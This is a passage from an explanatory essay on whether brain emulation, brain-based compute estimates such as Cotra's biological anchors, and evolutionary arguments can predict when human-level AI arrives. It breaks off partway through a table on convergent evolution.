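Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but a crawling worm is hard to film. It bends into loops and swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons. In one of the largest studies, researchers sampled activity less than twice a second in 16-minute sessions. Researchers also have to combine data from different worms, and as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two genetically identical worms of the same age.

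BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, shows what is possible with the available data. It links 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag, the only behaviour the model reproduces. Its builders checked five neurons against direct electrical measurements and estimated the rest from similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses, including whether each one excites or inhibits, until the network's activity resembled recordings.

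Another group ignored the biology and trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of activity. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data.

Using the wiring and the recordings together seems to work better, because the connectome shows where signals can go but not how strong they will be. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow let one model neuron affect another directly only where the connectome shows a connection. They then used recordings of the worm's responses to stimulation to estimate the strength of each effect. The fitted model recovered much of the measured signalling,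 including signalling between neurons with no direct connection, which could pass through other neurons.

The worm's history is therefore evidence against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible with better data, because for most of the forty years researchers could not record from many of the worm's neurons at once or stimulate them one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues add that no single organisation has had all the expertise the work requires.

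### Why learning rules are the hardest part

A copy that reproduced an adult brain's activity perfectly for an hour might still be unable to learn anything. Human-level AI has to learn new work, so a useful emulation needs the rules by which synapses change. A learning rule has roughly this form:

change in strength = f(activity of the sending neuron, activity of the receiving neuron, chemical signals, present strength)

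Ideally, a researcher would find *f* by measuring a synapse, recording what happens around it and then measuring it again. But every method of mapping all the synapses in a piece of tissue begins by killing the tissue, so the researcher sees each synapse only once and can't tell how it came to have that strength or how it would have changed next. Researchers can use microscopes to follow synapses in living animals over several weeks, but only a small sample of them. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still largely can't track such changes reliably. They found no substantial data on them even for the zebrafish larva, whose transparent brain makes it one of the easiest animals to study.

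A single snapshot of the wiring can still provide hints about how the brain learns. Two synapses that join the same pair of neurons have experienced the same spikes at both ends. If the learning rule depends only on those spikes, the two should end up about equally strong, so large differences would suggest that something else also matters. E11 Bio found in mouse tissue that certain large, complex synapses tend to be similar in size when they are close together on the same dendrite, which may mean that local conditions affect how they grow. But many learning rules could produce any such pattern.

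Changes also happen at very different speeds. Some synapses change within minutes, while branches take days or weeks to grow. A model fitted to a 16-minute recording could miss the slower changes and still pass every test its builders had data for.

The study of the fly's visual system shows what the circuit computes, but it leaves open how any animal learns. Lappalainen's team used standard machine learning methods to find settings that let the network detect motion, whereas a real fly gets its settings from its genes and development.

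This difficulty affects the three aims differently. Someone who wants to copy a particular adult could in principle recover that person's existing memories from a scan, but the copy might still be unable to form new ones. Someone who wants the brain's learning principle needs the learning rule itself, which the scan doesn't capture.

### A fly brain in a virtual body

The fruit fly has the most complete connectome of any animal with such varied behaviour. In 2026, some people claimed that an emulated fly brain was controlling a virtual body. The components for such a demonstration already existed.

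Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled nearly the whole fly brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The connectome sets the relative strength of every connection, and the neurotransmitter each neuron is predicted to release determines whether its connections excite or inhibit. The researchers had only one number left to adjust, which scales the strength of all the synapses together. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

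That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But its neurons are silent until someone activates them, it has no gap junctions, and it treats chemicals such as dopamine as ordinary excitation. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active, even at normal resting levels.

The other component is the body. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 65 body segments, can walk, groom and follow a scent around obstacles. A similar model by Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues can also fly and make rapid turns. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network, trained by reinforcement learning and by imitating the paths of real flies. The controllers in NeuroMechFly are also quite simple, although in one task the virtual fly uses the visual system from Lappalainen's team to follow another fly.

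Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of an emulated brain, since a virtual fly can walk and fly convincingly without a fly brain. Its behaviour is evidence only to the extent that it comes from the connectome. If the brain model only selects "walk" or "turn" and a trained controller moves the legs, most of the visible skill comes from the controller. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and see whether both lose the same abilities, as Shiu's team did for feeding.

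Schons's essay sets a stricter standard. He thinks an emulation needs at least the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and chemical signals, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He wrote in 2026 that no existing model has all of these. He describes Shiu's model as still far from a complete virtual fly, because most of the brain stays silent and the model can't fly, learn, socialise or sing. Schons and Shiu wrote the 2025 report together, so Schons is unlikely to be hostile to Shiu's work.

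### When a mouse or a human might follow

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a large brain simulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China described a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The researchers based the wiring on brain scans in which each point covered a cube three millimetres wide, large enough to contain hundreds of thousands of cells, so they had to guess the connections between individual neurons.

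When the model's activity was converted into the blood-flow signal that brain scanners measure, it had a correlation of 0.75 with a real scan across the cortex. The model still can't hold a conversation or solve a problem. Existing hardware can run a simulation with as many neurons as a person has, but the simulation is of little use without the right connections and settings.

Zanichelli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the field as a whole. They call the lack of data a more fundamental limitation than memory and communication between chips, which also limit large simulations. Researchers most need data on wiring and activity from the same animal, and they have very little of it. After hundreds of attempts, a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged its brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since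 2019.

The activity half of this data may never be complete for mammals. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The record is about a million neurons at once, all near the surface of a mouse's brain. In people, surgeons have recorded about a hundred neurons at a time from a single probe. According to the report, complete neuron-by-neuron recordings of a human brain are permanently out of reach. Builders would therefore have to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and chemistry determine its behaviour and apply this to a human connectome, a transfer that nobody has shown to work.

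The report's main text focuses on the work that remains, while Schons gives his own dates in his essay. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a zebrafish larva's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests a first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He says his uncertainty is high. The costs could easily be ten times greater, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the end of the century.

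He estimates that the whole human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, but he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The connectome estimate is based on today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the lower figure makes sense only if those prices fall a long way by the 2040s.

Schons doubts that AI will speed this up dramatically, because much of the work involves handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions that AI can't make faster. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from the data of many people. Replying to a question under his essay, Byrnes was pessimistic about copying an individual, because even a scan of every neuron and synapse would probably miss something that mattered to the person's character, especially in the brainstem. He expects human-level AI to arrive first.

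### Extracting the principle without the details

Byrnes accepts that the brain probably does many things in ways that nobody will work out in practice. He compares the brain to a circuit that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 by using artificial evolution on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It relied on hardware quirks that no engineer would use, including stray electrical effects between components, and it behaved differently on other chips of the same model. Biological evolution has had far longer to find such tricks in neurons, which also have far more quirks to exploit.

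In his view, this hardly matters to someone building AI. If a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and write their own code to do the same. His example is the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, but it produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of Python.

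He even says that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Any feature of the worm might be an accident, or it might help in a situation that arises once in five generations, and an observer can't tell which. Human intelligence is a definite set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, so researchers know what they are trying to explain.

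The experiments on wiring give him some support. The model of the fly's visual system used very simple units that don't fire spikes, and they were good enough once the researchers knew the task. One of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's students that does the teacher's task with different internal activity has failed as an emulation, but it would still satisfy a developer who only wants the task done.

In both cases, though, the researchers supplied the task and the training method, which are what Byrnes hopes to discover for the cortex. Knowing that people can converse and invent tools doesn't reveal what a particular circuit in the cortex computes, just as knowing that a computer plays chess doesn't reveal its program. People can also misjudge which function matters. For example, the one line of Python leaves out the stomach circuit's smooth changes from one rhythm to another.

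Byrnes is most confident in this claim for the neocortex, which he sees as a machine for making predictions and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an inborn reaction might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no simple explanation for why it exists. In his theory, those regions supply the rewards that guide the cortex, so an AI would need some substitute for them, though he doesn't think it would need most human social instincts.

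He believes researchers already vaguely understand the cortex and could turn this into human-level AI within a few decades, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He adds that many neuroscientists who know far more than he does expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation and how the cells carry it out, which he agrees could take that long. Some of them may mean this, but the disagreement could equally be about how hard the principle itself is to find.

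Finding a principle could also take much less data than emulating a brain. A connectome can rule out theories of the cortex that depend on connections that don't exist, and if the cortex really is uniform, a connectome of one small piece might be enough. The MICrONS project has already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons there. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons in the map.

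## How much computation training would take

Someone who worked out the cortex's learning principle from its wiring would still have to train a system that uses it. The brain offers an obvious estimate of how much computation this takes. A person needs about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn into an adult at the height of her abilities. At Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, the total is

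10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The lifetime anchor is an estimate that training would take as much computation as a brain performs from birth to adulthood. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, could do that much in a little over five days.

Any uncertainty about how much computation the brain does carries over directly to this estimate. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Byrnes puts the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at most and counts 20 years of growing up, which would give at most about 6×10²² FLOP. The choice of age changes the result by less than a factor of two.

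The calculation shows roughly how much computation is enough for a learner that has the brain's learning algorithm, its inborn structure and a human upbringing. A machine that lacks any of these might need far more.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the lifetime figure was probably much too low for the AI methods of her time. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares it with five other estimates of the computation needed to train "transformative AI", which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Such a system might not be able to do everything people can, so it may be a lower bar than human-level AI. Cotra assumed that developers would use the algorithms of 2020, with two to five years to adapt them.

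| Anchor | Assumption | Median training cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about as efficiently as a child, after a large allowance for worse design | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain learns from stretches of experience of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns from stretches of years | 3×10³³ FLOP | 10% |
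| Neural network, medium horizon | The stretches last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The stretches last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems in the evolution of humans | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | Training costs more than any of the anchors | No estimate | 10% |

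The weights are her own judgements. She puts 35% on anchors that require less computation than the medium-horizon estimate and 35% on possibilities that require more.

Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, for several reasons. The AI models of 2020 already trained on far more experience than a person gets. Paul Christiano's rough comparison of technology with nature suggested that artificial things typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn.

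She thought some company would already have built such a system if it took only 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar to play the video game *StarCraft*. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

That argument is reasonable for the methods of 2020, which her estimate was about. It isn't evidence against an undiscovered algorithm, because no company could have used one.

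Cotra tested the genome anchor in a similar way. The mouse genome is about as large as ours, at 7.5×10⁸ bytes. She imagined a network that runs at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which she thought might be enough to learn new video games as well as a person does. If it needed an hour of experience for each byte of the genome, training would take about 3×10²³ FLOP and cost $2.25 million. Nobody had such a network in 2020 despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

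### Why the neural-network anchors are so high

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training cost = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, measured at human speed. D is the number of examples it needs. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

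She set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she expected human-designed systems to be less efficient. To find D, she first estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expected a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. These ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3×10¹⁴.

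Larger networks need more examples. In her formula, the number of examples is D = K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters, K is a constant and α is about 0.8. Ten times as many parameters therefore need about 6.3 times as many examples. She had to extrapolate a long way, since GPT-3 had only 1.75×10¹¹ parameters.

Dividing her results by F gives the amount of experience they imply. The short-horizon figure of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to 10¹⁵ seconds, or about a million human lifetimes, and the long-horizon figure to ten trillion lifetimes. The short-horizon anchor is seven orders of magnitude above the original lifetime calculation, with six coming from the extra experience and one from the less efficient model.

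Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service model can learn most of its job from short exchanges, because a bad reply is usually bad regardless of how the call ends. But when running a company, it may take years to see whether a decision was right. In evolution, a change to the brain took about a generation to prove useful or not, so abilities like learning a new trade quickly might need horizons of years.

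However, skills learned over short periods may transfer to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota* played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. The program's fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

Cotra tried a simple model of such transfer, with skills at ten timescales from one second to 32 years. If 80% of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder to the next, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If the share is 20% each time, the average is about 4.4 years. The share is a guess, and lowering it from 80% to 20% multiplies the computation needed for training by about 150,000.

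### Twenty years or several hundred million

The same gap appears in the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation used in a year's work, which puzzled Byrnes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. This ratio is about seven orders of magnitude lower for people than for AI. If a second of learning takes about as much computation as a second of work, the ratio is the number of years of experience the learner needs. A person needs 20 years, and on Karnofsky's estimate the AI would need several hundred million, which is between the roughly 30 million and 100 billion years implied by Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors.

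One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that people die too soon to use their brains fully. Under Chinchilla scaling, a developer should give a network about 20 tokens for each parameter. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, should get 2×10¹⁵ tokens. A person taking in ten tokens a second would need about six million years to reach that number. Other causes of death kept early humans from living that long, so evolution may have favored large brains that learn quickly but never come close to their potential.

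Byrnes suspects this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the gap. His corrected memory estimate allows only about 10¹¹ parameters at one byte each, which would reduce the ideal lifetime to 6,000 years. People also stop improving at many skills, which is odd if they have had only a tiny fraction of the practice they could use. Chinchilla scaling describes transformers, so it may not apply to the cortex.

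If the brain computes at Byrnes's upper limit, 20 years of learning would take one RTX 4090 gaming card about 24 years, or 100 cards about three months if they could share the work perfectly. But if the ratio were 300 million, training a model that runs on one card would take LineShine about 11,000 years.

### Does the brain constrain a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks biological quantities are a poor guide to how much computation training would take. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with an imagined version of Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1988 that machines would match people by about 2010.

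Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's forecast failed because computing power is only one of the factors that determine when human-level AI arrives. The date also depends on how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and on how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for computing power but nothing comparable for the other two factors.

Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel. A fast chip can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors generally can't imitate a fast chip, because some calculations need the result of each step before the next can begin. Chips can also calculate exactly, while synapses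 are noisy.

He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. This is weaker support, because a machine could use less electricity while performing just as many operations.

Defenders of Cotra's method reply that she doesn't need to predict how people will actually build human-level AI. Epoch AI describes training one giant network as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when someone can afford it is a "soft upper bound" on when human-level AI will arrive. Somebody may first find a method that needs less computation, as Yudkowsky expects. But the date is an upper bound only if the brute-force approach would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of the brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

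So far the networks have done better than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that no new paradigm has replaced them and that improvement has remained fairly predictable. But developers have changed their training methods, so nobody has tested exactly the system he had in mind.

His objection is sound when applied to the difficulty threshold, because the minimum depends on the best design anyone could find, while figures such as 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP are based on how neural networks behaved in 2020. It is a weaker objection to an estimate of what companies will need if they keep building neural networks, because earlier networks are evidence about later ones.

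### Cotra's revised dates

Cotra combined her estimates of the computation needed for training with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra's largest error concerned algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She suspected progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and her forecast amounted to an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. Epoch later estimated the gain at about 200% a year.

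Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, would grow 3.6-fold a year. The later data, which also showed faster growth in physical computation, gave 10.7-fold. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor. Developers would close that gap in about 21 years at her growth rate and about 11 at the higher rate. Much of the faster growth comes from rising budgets, which can't increase at that pace indefinitely.

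Better algorithms also lower the anchors. If the computation required falls threefold every year, it falls about 700-fold in six years. With 2026 algorithms, the short-horizon figure would then be about 10²⁸ FLOP and the medium-horizon figure about 4×10³¹ FLOP.

Astral Codex Ten argues that AI's progress has already ruled out the idea that horizons of seconds are enough, since AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. But the length of a task differs from the horizon in Cotra's formula. A system might learn mainly from short stretches and still complete long tasks, in which case its success on those tasks would be evidence for a short training horizon.

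### Cannell's prediction about GPT-4's budget

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about the brain's efficiency, expected a much lower requirement. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he predicted that human-level AI would need roughly as much training computation as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that superintelligence would need far more. He estimated that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 years. In his view, evolution and machine-learning researchers have found much the same learning method, so intelligence depends mostly on the amount of training computation.

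OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeded that in 2024, using 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 4×10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Neither that model nor any larger one since has reached human level. Cannell was wrong if he meant that GPT-4's training computation would be enough with the methods developers were already using.

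However, he wrote "require", which makes his figure a minimum, and he gave no date. A developer who used more computation than this and failed would not have shown that the minimum is higher, because the algorithm might have caused the failure. The figure would be too high if someone built human-level AI with a small fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. It would look too low if the first such system took 10²⁸ FLOP and years of further research did little to reduce that amount.

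### Why 10²⁴ FLOP hasn't been enough

Large AI models have used far more computation in training than the lifetime anchor. The gap would be smaller if the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's best guess, but even his upper figure gives an anchor of only 10²⁶ FLOP, which some recent models have probably exceeded. The lifetime anchor therefore can't be enough for today's methods, though it could still be enough for better ones.

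Most visibly, the models learn from far more experience than people do. Cotra estimated that GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text at normal reading speed, OpenAI's *Dota* program on 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar on 10,000. Cannell assumes that people take in ten tokens a second, or about 10 billion in a lifetime. He puts GPT-3 at about 50 lifetimes and guesses that GPT-4 had 1,000. Counting tokens leaves out most of what a child sees, hears and touches, which could account for part of the gap. But people blind from birth still learn to reason and speak, so huge amounts of visual data can't be essential.

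One possible reason models learn poorly from data is the way developers divide computation between network size and training data. Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a network with 10¹⁴ parameters could train on 10¹⁰ tokens, one lifetime's worth, using 6×10²⁴ FLOP. A network with a hundredth of the parameters could train on 100 lifetimes' worth with the same computation. Cannell thinks training smaller networks on more data gives models such as GPT-4 more stored knowledge than any person but less ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

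Developers could test this by training a brain-sized network on one lifetime of data. Chinchilla scaling implies that an ordinary transformer trained this way would predict text worse than GPT-3 does. If it still learned new tasks as quickly as a person, the way computation is divided between network size and data would explain why people learn so quickly. Otherwise, size alone would not be enough to explain it.

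Cannell's other explanation is memory traffic. He estimates that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in and out of memory over 30 years, about one byte for each FLOP. Graphics chips do 100 to 1,000 operations for each byte they fetch. A run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP therefore moves 2×10²² to 2×10²³ bytes, so training GPT-4 probably moved less data than a brain does in 30 years.

Larger training runs make that explanation easier to test. At the same ratio, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would move 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ bytes, as much as a brain does across most of his range of estimates. If models trained at that scale still learn new work poorly, memory traffic probably isn't the main problem. A more direct test would compare two runs with equal arithmetic but very different amounts of memory traffic.

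Byrnes's explanation is that transformers use the wrong learning algorithm. Researchers could look for a better one by training different designs on the same limited experience and then giving them unfamiliar tasks. If he is right, some design should eventually learn far more from that experience than any transformer, and its advantage should remain as both get larger. If transformers closed the gap just by getting larger, that would be evidence against his explanation. Failing to find a better design would be weaker evidence against it, because researchers may not have tried the right one.

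Inherited structure could also account for much of the difference, because even a small amount of well-chosen structure in the genome might save a baby an enormous amount of learning. Cotra allowed for this when she raised the lifetime anchor, but nobody knows how large the allowance should be.

A model trained on trillions of tokens starts a new task with learned structure, much as people start with inherited structure, so the fairest comparison may begin after that training. Researchers could give the model and a group of people the same new job, absent from the model's training data, and count how much practice each needs. If they need similar amounts, the earlier training has made up for what humans inherit, and developers have to pay for it only once. If the model needs thousands of times as much practice, a lack of inherited structure is unlikely to be the main reason, and the learning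 algorithm is a more likely one.

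## What evolution shows, and what selection effects take away

The structure that a baby inherits came from evolution, which works without a designer or a plan. Some people conclude that human-level AI can't be extraordinarily hard to build. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine this argument, which Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had both made. It goes roughly like this:

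1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So producing human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution.
3. Engineers can search for designs better than evolution can, so it isn't extremely hard for them either.
4. Engineers will therefore probably build human-level AI before too long.

Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before people worked out how to.

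The third step is plausible because engineers can plan and use theory, while evolution mostly explores small random changes. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things people have managed that are relatively hard for evolution. But evolution produced living cells, apparently within several hundred million years of the first oceans, and nobody has yet built one from simple chemicals. Shulman and Bostrom add that confidence in engineers needs its own evidence. Someone who was already sure that engineers could solve even extremely hard problems wouldn't need to appeal to evolution.

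### The cost of running evolution again

Another version of the argument doesn't rely on engineers having good ideas. They could simply run an artificial evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence, if the computer were fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast it would have to be. They started with 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and gave each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, which makes 10²⁴. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Then they imagined simulating those 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year:

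computing speed = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × (years of evolution ÷ years of running time)

The simplest neuron models in the paper take about 1 FLOP/s per neuron and the most detailed about 10¹⁰, so the computer would need 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. (The paper gives the low end as 10³¹, but its inputs come to 10³⁴.) The supercomputer LineShine falls short of this range by 16 to 26 orders of magnitude.

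Cotra's evolution anchor is a total amount of computation rather than a speed. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s. She took about 10²¹ such animals to be alive at any time, and nervous systems to have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

LineShine would need more than a million billion years to do this much computation. A computer running for a year at the speeds Shulman and Bostrom give would perform between 3×10⁴¹ and 3×10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's figure is just below the bottom of their range.

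Engineers could surely search more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same fatal mutations occur again and again. Intelligence also has drawbacks, including a brain that uses a lot of energy and a long childhood, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests, and could judge a design without simulating a whole lifetime. Cotra adds that the size of animal populations depends on what their environment can support, and is probably far larger than an efficient search needs.

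Shulman and Bostrom say these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to narrow the range. With savings of five orders of magnitude, the search would still need far too much computing power to be practical. If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, five machines like LineShine could run the search even on their highest figure.

Machine learning is already more efficient than evolution at some things. At the rate Cotra estimates for evolution's computation, AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP of training equals a hundredth of a second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. But it learned only one game, and other abilities, such as picking up new skills quickly, might be much harder to match.

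The total could also be too low. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that the anchor counts the computation done by animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. One reader replied that the creatures might only need to play fairly simple games for a very long time. Using as much computation for the environment as for the neurons would just double the total, but it would allow only 10⁴ FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. That might be enough for a very simple game but is far too little for realistic physics. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving abstract reasoning would closely resemble nature.

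### Why observers always find that intelligence arose

The second step has a less obvious problem, called an observation selection effect, which is a bias that arises because observations can come only from places with observers. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that almost no planet with life ever produces it. On the rare planet that does, the inhabitants will study their own history and find that evolution succeeded, just as they would if intelligence were common.

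Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. People could have evolved on a planet without either animal. So if one theory predicts sonar on 90% of planets like ours and another predicts it on 1%, finding sonar on Earth favours the first theory by 90 to 1.

For intelligence, the result depends on how we reason from our own existence. Take two hypotheses that seem equally likely beforehand. On the easy one, intelligence arises on 1 in 10 planets with life, and on the hard one it arises on 1 in 10¹⁵. If the universe has 10²⁰ planets with life, the easy hypothesis predicts 10¹⁹ civilisations and the hard one predicts 100,000. Observers exist either way. (With only 10¹⁰ such planets, the hard hypothesis would probably produce no observers at all, and our existence would be strong evidence against it.)

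Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to. Shulman uses a version in which Earth is a random sample from the planets with civilisations. Every one of those planets has intelligent life on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even:

easy : hard = 0.5 × 1 : 0.5 × 1 = 1 : 1

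Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should, other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In practice, they multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in their own situation. If every civilisation has the same number of people, this gives

easy : hard = 0.5 × 10¹⁹ : 0.5 × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ : 1

Shulman illustrates the self-indication assumption (SIA) with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random phone number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. Under SIA, existing is a bit like getting a call, but critics can reply that, unlike the people who might be called, nobody was there to be selected before they existed.

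Both rules have known difficulties. SSA's answer depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Suppose the class contains one simple animal from every planet with life and one intelligent being from every planet where intelligence arises. Intelligent beings then make up about 9% of the class on the easy hypothesis and about one part in 10¹⁵ on the hard one, so SSA favours the easy hypothesis almost as strongly as SIA does. If the class is all humans who will ever live, SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument, in which our early place in history is evidence that humanity will end fairly soon.

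SIA is troubling because it can overwhelm almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom consider a hard hypothesis on which intelligence arises on 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that it exists. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* thought the infinite case was a reason to be careful with infinity rather than a flaw in SIA.

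If the hard hypothesis is true, the evolution anchor would also no longer be an upper limit. If only 1 planet in 10¹⁵ produces intelligence, a single rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it. Engineers would need about 10¹⁵ reruns on average for one success, which would take about 10⁵⁶ FLOP.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who accept SIA can keep the evolutionary argument mostly unchanged. Everyone else needs evidence that observers wouldn't be bound to find. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, provides some, because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, not that other lineages did.

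The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach a bucket of food. The ancestors of elephants separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and one review found elephants comparable to the non-human great apes, partly because they use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

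These animals help locate possible hard steps. A hard step is a change that intelligence requires but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

| Animal | Hard step it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
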